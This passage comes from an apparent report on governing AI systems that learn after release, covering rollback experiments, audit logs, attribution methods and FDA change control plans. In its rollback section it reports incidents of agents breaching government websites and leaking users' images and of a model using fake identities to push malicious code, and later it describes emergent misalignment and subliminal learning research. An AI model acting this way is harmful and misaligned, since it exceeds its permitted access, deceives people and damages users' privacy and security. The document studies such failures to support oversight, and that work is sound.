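In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested what happens when an operator restores an agent's instructions but keeps its memories. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and sent the agent repeated messages from users who valued speed. The agent chose which of these interactions to remember. Tallam then restored the original description and left the memories in place.

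Another model scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to install a security patch when information was incomplete. On a scale from 1 to 7, the decisive style averaged 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the original description returned. Tallam measures the remaining change with a "hysteresis ratio":

H = (5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

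A ratio of 0 would mean that the old behaviour had fully returned, and a ratio of 1 would mean that restoring the description had no effect. About two-thirds of the change remained.

This was a small experiment with one agent and one judge. The memories could also contain direct requests, including one to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. Such requests might have made the agent equally decisive even if nobody had edited its description, but Tallam did not test this. The result still illustrates how an operator can restore the visible instructions, check that they are correct, and have an agent that behaves quite differently.

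The remaining behaviour also may not be a fault. If a team wants quick answers, an assistant that remembers this is working as intended. An operator would have to decide whether the rollback should remove that preference, which can't be determined from a snapshot.

In a second experiment, Tallam collected 240 answers from GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 and measured how far their meaning had moved from the original answers. After restoration, the answers were on average 78% and 80% as far from the originals as they had been before it. But the memory was a fixed set of 50 unrelated technical questions and answers, so the edited description could not have shaped it. The high ratios may only mean that any extra text changes a model's answers. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from a lasting effect of the edit.

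Tallam observes that if the operator of an agent with frozen weights restores the description and clears the memory, the model receives exactly the input it received at the start. Its behaviour should then return to what it was, apart from random variation. The danger for these agents is an incomplete rollback, and a complete snapshot largely removes that danger.

Weights need a checkpoint as well. Tallam offers a rough score for how hard each part of an agent is to govern:

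g = μc(1 − r) ÷ (o + 0.05),

where μ is how fast the part changes, c how strongly it affects the rest of the system, r how reversible it is and o how easily people can observe it, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Tallam's illustrative values give 0.02 for the agent's description of itself, 0.61 for memory and 0.90 for weights. The score for weights assumes that they are almost irreversible (r = 0.10). If reliable checkpoints raised r to 0.90, the score would fall to 0.10. These values are not measurements, but they suggest that much of the difficulty of governing weights comes from being unable to go back.

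### Rollbacks that fail

An operator that has saved a snapshot may still be unable to use it. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to upgrade robots' skills, gives four reasons. The saved state may be corrupt, it may depend on software that has since changed, the decision to roll back may come too late, or the system may no longer be able to stop safely, for example because a robot is holding something heavy.

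One study tested rollback on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. The study activated an upgraded skill, then introduced problems such as noisy sensors and delayed movement. Across five runs with 48 rollback attempts each, 79.6% of the attempts returned the arm to a safe, working state.

Before each upgrade, a check tested whether the system could still recover if the new version failed. Qin and colleagues estimate that success would have fallen to 58.3% without this check. They calculated this figure from existing logs, so it is less certain than the 79.6%. The check matters because an upgrade can make rollback harder. In one of their examples, a new version of a grasping skill uses more force and skips an alignment step. Each movement stays within the safety limits, but the rollback procedure relied on the skipped step.

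Real robots may do worse, because the simulator can restore an earlier position instantly, while a real arm has to move there without hitting anything. Software agents face a similar problem if a rollback interrupts them halfway through a payment or a database change. It makes sense for operators to rehearse a rollback before releasing an update, and again when tools or memory formats change.

### What it costs to keep old states

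A model with one trillion parameters (weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At Composer's maximum pace of about 1,750 versions a year, keeping a full copy of every version would take 3,500 terabytes for each year of releases. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing one year's copies would cost $70,000 a month. A large developer could afford this, but a small company might not be able to.

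One full copy and a year of differences, at the size assumed earlier for Composer, would take only about 11 terabytes and cost around $215 a month. But restoring version 1,500 would mean applying 1,500 differences in order, and one damaged file would spoil every later version. Adding a full copy each week would bring the total to about 113 terabytes and keep every version within about 34 updates of a full copy.

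These figures cover only the weights. Many training methods also keep two running averages for each weight, which affect its next update. At four bytes per average, saving them would add 8 terabytes to each full copy. They matter only for resuming training exactly, so an operator that mainly wants to serve old versions again could save them less often.

Suppose each of a million customers has a personal add-on of 50 million trained weights, which takes up 0.1 gigabytes. One snapshot of all the add-ons would take 100 terabytes, compared with two million terabytes for a separate full model for each customer. Daily snapshots of the add-ons for a year would take 36.5 petabytes, over ten times as much as storing every full version of the shared model. Keeping daily snapshots for 30 days and monthly ones for the other eleven months would reduce this to about 4.1 petabytes. If each customer instead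 had one megabyte of text memories, a snapshot of all of them would take only a terabyte.

### Losing what the system learned later

Suppose update 40 was harmful and the operator discovers this at update 100. Restoring version 39 removes the fault but also discards the 60 updates that followed it. If each of those had raised the system's success rate by 0.05 percentage points, the rollback would lose 3 points of improvement. At one update every five hours, it would undo nearly 13 days of learning.

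The loss is greater if the operator kept fewer snapshots to save money on storage. If it had archived only every tenth version, the latest clean state would be version 30, and the rollback would discard nine more harmless updates. If it had kept only the 50 most recent versions, it would have no clean state at all. Snapshots therefore need to go back further than the longest time a fault is likely to stay hidden, which is more than a year for an operator that relies on annual audits.

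Updates that follow a harmful one may not be worth keeping. Composer, for example, would have learned them from responses to a model that already had the fault, and some might have reinforced it. But others might have contained important repairs, such as a fix for a security weakness, which a rollback would undo.

Whether to roll back should depend on how serious the fault is. Cursor could reasonably keep training a model that asked too many questions, because the harm was small. If a model encourages people to stop taking medication, the operator should roll it back immediately, even if that means losing two weeks of improvements. The operator can then prepare a corrected version while the old one serves users, perhaps by replaying the later updates without the harmful one.

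Research on agents suggests another way to reduce the loss. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent that is stuck on a task can ask to return to an earlier state and keep a lesson about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* similarly preserves a memory of earlier attempts. Both deal with single tasks, but an operator could do something similar with a whole system by restoring version 39 and adding a few written rules drawn from updates 41 to 100. The result would differ from the system that auditors examined, so it would need testing again.

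### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring a model does not reverse what it has already done. OpenAI's rollback changed the advice ChatGPT gave from then on, but it could not undo what users had already done on the earlier advice. Similarly, if an agent has sent an email, granted a refund or written code that a customer now uses, rolling back the agent does not undo those actions.

Incidents in 2026 involved more serious actions. OpenAI admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and several American government websites, and had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes an AI model that created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. These incidents may not have involved learning after release,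 but restoring an earlier version of a model cannot make leaked images private again or remove malicious code from someone else's computer.

The remedy in such cases is to find out who was affected, tell them and help repair the damage. To do this, an operator needs to act quickly and to have a record of the system's actions as well as snapshots of its state. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*, an OpenAI agent gained access to four Australian government websites in June, but the government heard about it only in September, through a general email address. OpenAI later apologised.

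A developer also cannot roll back copies of a model that other people control. If it publishes the model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the faulty version. A company that runs a copy on its own servers may decline the rollback or never hear of it. The developer can still warn users and withdraw support for the faulty version.

The faulty model's output may also have passed into other systems, for example if another agent stored it in memory or a developer used it to train a different model. In OpenAI's case, users' ratings of the flattering answers could have caused further trouble if they had stayed in the data for the next update. An operator should set aside any data it collected while the fault was active until someone has checked it.

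### Who should be able to order a rollback

OpenAI itself decided to roll back GPT-4o. It acted within days, while users were complaining publicly and after its chief executive had admitted the problem. A developer would feel less pressure to act if users liked the faulty version or could not see the fault, and it might then lose customers by rolling back.

There is a good case for making emergency rollbacks easy. If the operator first saves the current state, it can reverse a mistaken rollback within a day or so and lose little. Staff on duty should therefore be able to order a rollback without waiting for senior managers, and an automatic monitor could trigger one for serious faults. Saving the faulty state also preserves evidence for investigators. Resuming learning or restoring the withdrawn version should require more senior approval, because a mistake then would expose users to the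 fault again.

If rollbacks are easy, an attacker who knows of a weakness in an old version might try to trigger a return to it. Operators can limit this risk by allowing emergency rollbacks only to versions that have recently passed security tests.

It might be useful to let the system ask for a rollback, as the agent in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* can. That agent's rollback tool accepts only a reason, and the request cannot directly change the agent's environment. A deployed system that learns could likewise report that something had gone wrong, but it should not be able to alter or delete its own snapshots, since a fault in what it had learned could affect how it used that ability.

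Customers also have a claim, particularly if they have their own instances. A law firm should be able to undo a bad lesson in its own copy without the developer's permission. If the developer orders the rollback, customers need notice, because a sudden return to an older version could harm a hospital that has built its procedures around the current one. The model of human authority in Qin and colleagues' prototype is too simple to help with such conflicts because, as they acknowledge, it leaves out delayed approvals and cases where several operators share control.

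Tallam distinguishes an agent's permission to act from its permission to "become", or change internally. Most companies control which files an agent may open or which payments it may make, but few have rules on how far its behaviour may change. If the operator and its customers agreed on those limits before learning began, a later rollback would be less contentious because they would already have decided which changes justify one.

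Outside bodies have less direct control. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a preliminary injunction, arguing that AI development should not continue without better safeguards, TechCentral.ie reports. Such an order could stop new work but would not necessarily replace a model already in use. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER bill might push a developer to restore an earlier version but would not by themselves require it. Corrective action under EU law may come closer to requiring it.

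A regulator with the power to order a rollback would still depend heavily on the developer, which has the snapshots and knows how they differ. A sensible order would specify the behaviour that must stop and a deadline, and let the developer propose a version to restore. An independent auditor could then test that version before it returned to full use. If the developer had kept no suitable snapshot, the regulator could only suspend the system or let it run while the developer trained a correction.

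## Tracing a change in behaviour to the experience that caused it

Restoring an earlier snapshot removes a fault but does not identify its cause, which someone has to find to stop the fault from returning. An update record could help establish what the system encountered (exposure), how its weights or memory differed afterwards (change of state) and whether it would have behaved differently without a particular experience (causation).

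Good logs can show what an agent was exposed to and how its state changed, but an experiment is needed to show what caused a change in behaviour. The logs of the simulated customer service agent that became unsafe around round 60 contained an unreasonable refund and the high rating that followed it. The timing makes the refund a plausible cause, but the agent had other interactions in the same ten rounds. To test whether the refund was responsible, a researcher would have to remove it from the agent's memory and run the agent again.

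### The fields of an update record

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents an audit trail design with working code. The design records every event, such as a training run or a change of settings, as an entry with the same core fields. The right-hand column below lists what else a system that learns from use would need to record. Most of it could go in the design's free-form "details" field.

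| Question | Fields in the design | Useful additions for a system that learns |
|---|---|---|
| What did it learn from? | Dataset identifier | Source of each item, any model that generated it, order of use in training |
| What changed? | Event type, model and deployment identifiers, details | Instance, snapshots before and after, version of the reward, random seed |
| Who acted, and when? | Actor, system, timestamp | The rule that triggered an automatic update |
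| Has anyone altered the log? | Hashes of this entry and the previous one, optional signature | A recent hash held by an outside body |

The design treats prompts, retrieval indexes, tool definitions and safety policies as versioned assets, so it also covers changes that don't affect the weights. Each approval or waiver has its own entry, which gives the reason and the name of the person responsible. In *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) want logs to also record how each change affected later behaviour. This takes more work because someone has to test the system before and after every update.

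A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Each entry's hash depends on its own contents and on the hash before it:

h_k = SHA-256(entry_k, h_{k−1}).

SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes completely if any part of the input changes. If someone edits entry 40, its contents no longer match its hash, and an auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. But an operator that controls the whole log could edit entry 40 and recompute every later hash, or delete the last ten entries, and the chain would still appear intact. An outside body should therefore hold a recent hash, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest using external timestamping services. Auditors still cannot use the hashes to detect events that the operator never logged.

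To protect privacy, a log can store hashes and redacted summaries of conversations instead of the full text. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that the system received a particular text, if somebody still has that text. But nobody can retrain a model on a hash, so such a log supports fewer experiments than one that keeps the full text.

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation". In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The log would show which version was running, which prompts it was using and who had approved it, but the bank would still have to investigate why the customer received that advice.

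### Finding the update that changed the behaviour

If the operator has kept snapshots, an investigator can narrow the search without a theory of how the model learns. Suppose the first of 1,750 versions behaves well and the last does not. The investigator tests the version in the middle, keeps whichever half contains the change, and repeats. Each test halves the range, so about 11 tests are enough to find the update at which the fault appeared.

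This search works if the fault appeared once and persisted. If behaviour declined a little with each update, there is no single update to find. Even a successful search identifies only a batch of experiences, which for Cursor's Composer could contain billions of tokens from many users.

### Removing an experience and training again

The most direct test of causation is to retrain the system without the suspect experience and compare the results. *dattri* (2024), a software library for tracing behaviour to training data, describes retraining as a gold standard for judging faster methods.

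Training depends partly on chance, such as the order of the examples, so a single comparison between models trained with and without an example proves little. *LoRIF* (2026) reports a test of 50 examples on GPT2-small, a very small language model by current standards. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 more that each omitted one example. This took 50 × 51 = 2,550 training runs, which would be infeasible for a model with a trillion weights.

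Replay takes less computation than full retraining because the operator starts from a snapshot taken just before the suspect experience and repeats only the later updates, leaving that experience out. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) shows that replay can be exact. Its system logs 32 bytes for each small batch of training data and keeps an ordered list of the examples. The researchers tested models with up to 2.8 billion weights on a single processor in a fixed software environment, and could reproduce a training run bit for bit and repeat it without selected data. Developers train the largest models on many processors at once, where tiny differences in the order of calculations can lead to different weights when a run is repeated.

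The compute needed for a replay also depends on where the suspect data appeared in training. If k items are scattered at random, the earliest appears on average after a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the run, so a replay must repeat the remaining k/(k + 1). That is half of the run for one item and 90% for nine. *Unlearning at Scale* likewise finds that removing data concentrated late in training takes little compute, while removing a large amount of scattered data requires an almost complete replay.

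*SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a system that trains each new version from scratch on that version's own store of examples. The store therefore fully determines the version, and an investigator could delete one example, retrain and compare the results. Xie argues that "at kilobyte scale" retraining from scratch takes fewer resources than the usual techniques for preventing catastrophic forgetting.

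This does not carry over directly to large models. A two-terabyte model with a trillion weights is a billion times larger than a two-kilobyte one, and no developer could train it from scratch every few hours. The store would also have to include the original training data and every user conversation the model had learned from. A more realistic option is to keep the base model fixed and replay only what a customer's small add-on has learned since release.

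When a system learns from its users, even an exact replay can't show the full effect of removing an experience. Suppose Cursor removed one week's feedback from the training of its Composer model and repeated the later updates. The later feedback would still come from people who had used the original model. Without that week's feedback, Composer would have written different code and received different responses, and nobody can collect those responses now.

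### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of retraining from a model that has already finished training. For a training example z and a measure of behaviour φ, such as how likely the model is to give harmful advice, the influence is

I(z) = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The trained weights are θ̂, and the gradient of the error, ∇L(z, θ̂), shows which way example z pulls them. The Hessian, H, describes how the error on the whole training set curves around θ̂. Its inverse converts the example's pull into the shift in weights that would follow if the example counted slightly more. ∇φ then converts that shift into a change in behaviour. A positive result means that φ would increase if the example counted more.

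A model with one weight shows both the idea and its main weakness. Suppose it is trained to find the number with the smallest average error from 1, 2, 3 and 10, where the error is half the squared distance. It learns the mean, 4. Here H = 1, and the influence of the example 10 on the weight is 10 − 4 = 6. Each example is a quarter of the data, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 would change the weight by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The correct result is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3. The prediction is wrong because the formula is exact only for very small changes, and a quarter of the data is a large change. With a thousand examples, the error in this simple case would be about 0.1% of the change.

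For large models, the Hessian is the main practical obstacle. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a billion weights would need 10¹⁸ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) approximates it with EK-FAC, which combines much smaller matrices, and applies the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. The paper also reports that an example's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order, so the scores may depend heavily on how an example presents its information.

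Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian term and the formula's assumption that training has settled at a minimum, which may not hold after fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Their most basic objection is that a change in the weights does not necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour.

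A newer approach follows the effect of each example through the whole training run instead of looking only at the final weights. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that an algorithm called REPLAY does this with about as much compute as the training itself. *GUILD* (2026) explains that REPLAY rebuilds intermediate versions of the model from saved checkpoints as needed. An operator's snapshots would therefore be useful here too. *MAGIC* (2025) uses the results to predict almost exactly how a model's outputs would change with its training data. These predictions look much more reliable than those from ordinary influence functions. But an investigator would need the complete training data and roughly the compute of another training run, and the method doesn't account for how different training data would have changed later user feedback.

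### Emergent misalignment

These methods are needed partly because harmful behaviour can come from training data that does not resemble it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also behaved in toxic and harmful ways when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

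The controls are good evidence that the insecure code caused the change. They also show that the same kind of code had a different effect when the request gave an innocent reason for it. An update record that kept the answers but dropped the requests would omit what distinguished the two cases.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tried to identify which examples were responsible. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, mostly on other subjects, and had another model score ten answers to each. The original model gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time, but after training about 45% of its answers were misaligned. The researchers ranked the examples with influence functions, removed a fifth of them and retrained, using 12 combinations of random starting points and data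 orders for each test:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least influence | almost 55% |

The influence ranking was clearly informative, but removing the 1,180 most influential examples still left a badly misaligned model, and training on a random 5% of the data produced about the full effect. The examples were largely interchangeable, so omitting any one of them would almost certainly have made no measurable difference, although together they caused the change. Checking whether the fault would have occurred without a given example would therefore rule out every example as a cause.

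Judging the examples by their content was a poor substitute for measuring their influence. Paulo and colleagues also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a program that detects harmful content, but removing those it rated worst did not significantly change the result. Influential examples tended to be moderately more overconfident and more obviously wrong, but the researchers could not explain what made them influential.

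The rankings also varied between models. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was usually 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for the other subjects. An investigator needs the actual system, or a snapshot of it, because rankings from a similar public model could point to the wrong examples.

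Other studies from 2026 raise doubts about how researchers measure the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models and 13 training datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. An investigator therefore needs to define the behaviour narrowly before looking for its cause.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how easily attribution can go wrong even when researchers can examine the training data. At first, a few well-behaved training examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately. The researchers later found that the length of the training responses largely explained the recovery. Once they evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

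### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a model can acquire a trait from training data in which a reader would see nothing wrong, which they call subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the trait. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, a careful reader could see that the training data was bad.

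Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely followed the same design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything else, fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and asked it 50 questions 100 times each. When the teacher loved wolves, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% without the training.

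The effect was strongest when low-rank adaptation added a moderate number of weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. When they tested the student from the wolf experiment without the prompt it had seen in training, the figure fell to 12.9%. An auditor who tested with a different prompt from the one customers use could therefore miss such a trait.

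If this finding holds more widely, a system like Composer, whose developer trains all its weights, is less exposed to the effect than a customer's small add-on. Whether the finding does hold more widely is uncertain, because Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

The transfer is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that it can also happen between different models if the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects. When a system trains on its own output, teacher and student always share an origin. If the operator rolls back to the old weights but keeps examples that the faulty version generated, the fault could therefore return through data that looks harmless.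 An update record should identify which version generated each text, so that the operator can find and remove the faulty version's output.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that ordinary inspection of the data would not detect the signal. But when they gave teacher models a trait by adding a "steering vector", a fixed direction, to the models' internal activity, the gradients from training on the teachers' data correlated with that vector. An auditor might therefore detect the trait from how the data would change a model. This is an early result, and the auditor would need to know which trait to look for.

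### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which use a similar idea to predict the effect of data before training. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and a persona vector is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can derive a persona vector from a plain-language description of the trait.

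To screen a training example, the developer calculates its projection difference:

D = vᵀ[a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

where v is the persona vector, x the prompt, y the answer in the training data, y′ the answer the model would currently give, and a the activations for each. A high value means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer does, so training on it should push the model towards the trait. The subtraction matters because an answer that the model would have given anyway teaches it little.

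*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that this formula is a simplified influence function. Scoring 1,000 examples with the formula took 142 seconds, while ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to invert the Hessian. At these rates, scoring an update with a million examples on the same equipment would take about 39 hours instead of 13 days. A simpler score, which leaves out the model's own answer, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples.

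Kowal and colleagues also tested that simpler score on real conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2–3% were toxic. Training on all of them raised a model's "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3 on a 100-point scale. Training on only the 5% with the safest scores produced an evil score of 0.8 and the same ability to follow instructions. These differences are small, but the method removed some harmful influence without requiring the toxic examples to be identified in advance.

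Both vector methods became much less reliable when the training data was unlike the behaviour of interest. On a dataset of mathematical mistakes, the simpler score sometimes failed completely to find the examples that made a model more "evil". This is a serious weakness because in emergent misalignment, the training data doesn't resemble the behaviour it causes. The slower gradient-based methods remained more reliable.

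For a system that keeps learning, it also matters whether a vector stays valid as the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors from early in the training of OLMo 3 7B could still steer the finished model. This is encouraging, but it does not show that an old vector still predicts the effect of new data. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 32 traits and found only moderate correlations, of about 0.6, when screening with the geometry of the vectors. It recommends first trying to elicit a trait directly, then using the vectors as confirmation.

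An operator could reasonably run persona vectors on every update as a warning that takes little compute, and use influence functions or replay only when tests find a problem. The warning covers only traits that somebody has thought to describe.

### Tracing behaviour to a stored memory

Causation is much easier to test when a system learns by storing entries in agent memory and its weights stay fixed. The investigator restores a snapshot, deletes the suspect entry and repeats the request, with no retraining. Because answers vary, the investigator has to do this many times. However, the usual formula requires only about 59 runs with the entry and 59 without it to distinguish a harmful response rate of 30% from one of 10%.

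The log must record which entries the agent retrieved when it caused the harm. An entry that never reached the model's context could not have directly affected that answer, so this record may rule out nearly all of them. Experiences learned through weight updates can't be ruled out this way, because training blends their effects together and every answer draws on the result.

Memories can still be interchangeable. If the agent can learn the same lesson from any of five stored refunds, deleting one may change nothing, because the agent retrieves another. The investigator should also test deleting related entries as a group. Any entries the agent based on them should be deleted too, which is possible only if the log links each entry to its sources.

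The test also requires the original model. Many companies build agents on a model that another company hosts, and the host may have withdrawn the version the agent used by the time of an investigation. A complete copy of the agent's memory would then not be enough to reproduce what happened.

### What a regulator or court could infer from a complete log

A regulator with a complete log and the matching snapshots could establish which version was running, what it had learned from, who approved the last update and whether anyone ignored a failed test. These facts may be enough to show that an operator was careless, even if nobody can identify the experience that caused the harm. The regulator could often also test the snapshots to find the update after which the behaviour appeared.

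It would usually be hard to attribute a change in the weights to one user's conversation. An influence score can help narrow the search, but it should not count as proof unless retraining or replay confirms it. Courts often ask whether harm would have occurred "but for" a particular event, and the experiment with bad career advice suggests that removing the whole dataset could prevent the harm even if removing any single example would not. A claim about a group of examples, such as all the feedback from one week, is easier to test and more likely to be confirmed.

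A log full of innocent-looking data would not prove that a system had learned nothing harmful. An operator that cites such a log in its defence should also have to show how the system behaved before and after the update.

The evidence a regulator can reasonably demand therefore depends on where the learning is stored. If it is stored in agent memory or a small add-on, the regulator could require the operator to rerun the system without the suspect material and report the difference. If it is stored in a large model that many customers share, the regulator may have to accept evidence about which update introduced the fault, supported by a replay of that update if the operator has kept the data.

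## US medical-device rules that approve changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approves some software changes before they happen, whereas audits, rollbacks and update records deal with changes that have already happened. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes how it intends to alter its software, how it will test each new version and what results that version must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

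### Judging a device once

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. High-risk devices need premarket approval. Many others go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A third route, De Novo, is for lower-risk devices that have no such equivalent. After authorisation, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission. A manufacturer that retrained its software every month might therefore have to make twelve submissions a year.

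This gives manufacturers a strong reason to sell "locked" devices, whose models stay frozen between versions, instead of "adaptive" ones that learn in use. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) discusses what ethicists call "the update problem", in which the FDA must choose between authorising only the version it has examined and authorising an algorithm that will go on learning afterwards.

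The FDA first proposed change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019, and Congress authorised them by statute in December 2022. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that the final version widened the focus from machine learning to AI in general and added a section on version control. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same basic plan. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes defined in advance.

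*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is non-binding FDA guidance, but an authorised plan has legal force. The FDA warns that departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded". The agency could then ask a court to stop sales or seize the product.

### The three parts of a plan

In the first part, the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change, gives a reason for it and specifies how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan might cover retraining on more data of the same kind, making the device compatible with a new scanner, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

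The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test its performance and release the update for each change. The manufacturer must keep test data away from the people and programs that develop the model, and the test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The protocol also fixes the acceptance criteria in advance, so the manufacturer cannot easily lower them after a disappointing result.

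The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the version just before it. The comparison with the original guards against slow decline, which Cursor's release tests for Composer could miss.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, first individually and then together. It must also consider how one change affects another. Such an assessment would have been useful to OpenAI before its April 2025 GPT-4o update, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

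### Automatic updates and differences between sites

The guidance covers software that updates itself, which the FDA also calls continuous learning. But the agency promises only to "consider" plans for such updates, because they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set limits on automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. In all six worked examples, the manufacturer makes the changes itself.

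Automatic updates also need a lot of test data. If a device updated itself daily and each version needed 2,000 new cases with answers checked by doctors, the manufacturer would need 730,000 cases a year. It could reuse cases, but developers might gradually learn which changes raise the score on them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

A plan must state whether each update will go to every device or differ between hospitals or patients. For local updates, the manufacturer must explain which local conditions justify a difference, and the labelling should describe the version each site uses. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. Its manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition and releases the new version only at the sites where it applies.

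Local updates can make a device more accurate at each hospital while making the product as a whole harder to understand. A doctor who works at two hospitals could receive different advice about identical patients from software with the same name. Each hospital's version would also need its own local test data, and a small hospital may have too few patients with a rare condition to provide it.

### Versions, labels and monitoring

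The section on version control mostly concerns versions of the plan. Each plan has a title and a version number, which the FDA cites when it authorises the device. Changing the plan will generally require a new submission. A manufacturer that later applies to make a change outside the plan should summarise the changes it has already made under the plan. The FDA does not intend to review again whether those earlier changes were adequate.

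Rollback appears only in an appendix, where the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". This is surprisingly little attention for the quickest remedy when an update goes wrong. The manufacturer of a locked device can probably reinstall the last version easily, but the manufacturer of a device that learned separately at fifty hospitals would need snapshots from each.

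Under the labelling recommendations, manufacturers should tell users that the device contains machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change how it performs or how they need to use it. After an update, the label should give the device's current performance and describe the data behind the change. It should not mention planned changes that the manufacturer has not made, because users might think the device already has them.

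The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they release updates. It asks how they will link adverse events to particular updates, detect worse performance in subgroups of patients, and track wrong diagnoses that do not count as adverse events, but it leaves the answers to each manufacturer. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticises current guidance for not specifying how to quantify safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes continuous limits on measures such as calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted risks match what happens to patients. Devices that stayed well within the limits could then be reviewed less often.

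The FDA's adverse-event database would be a poor substitute for such monitoring. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, points out that the database cannot capture gradual decline in performance, because such decline is not a reportable event.

### When an update fails its tests

The protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording any failure it cannot resolve and to withholding the update. But the manufacturer may test again if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. This is reasonable if, say, someone loaded the wrong test images, but a manufacturer could abuse it by retesting until a bad version passes. A bad version with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). An inspector should therefore check how often a manufacturer has retested and what reasons it gave.

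A manufacturer can also break the plan by making a permitted change with a method the plan doesn't allow. In a second version of the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the model for the agreed group of patients but has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding which answers are correct). The FDA would require a new submission even though the plan listed the change.

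### A worked example from intensive care

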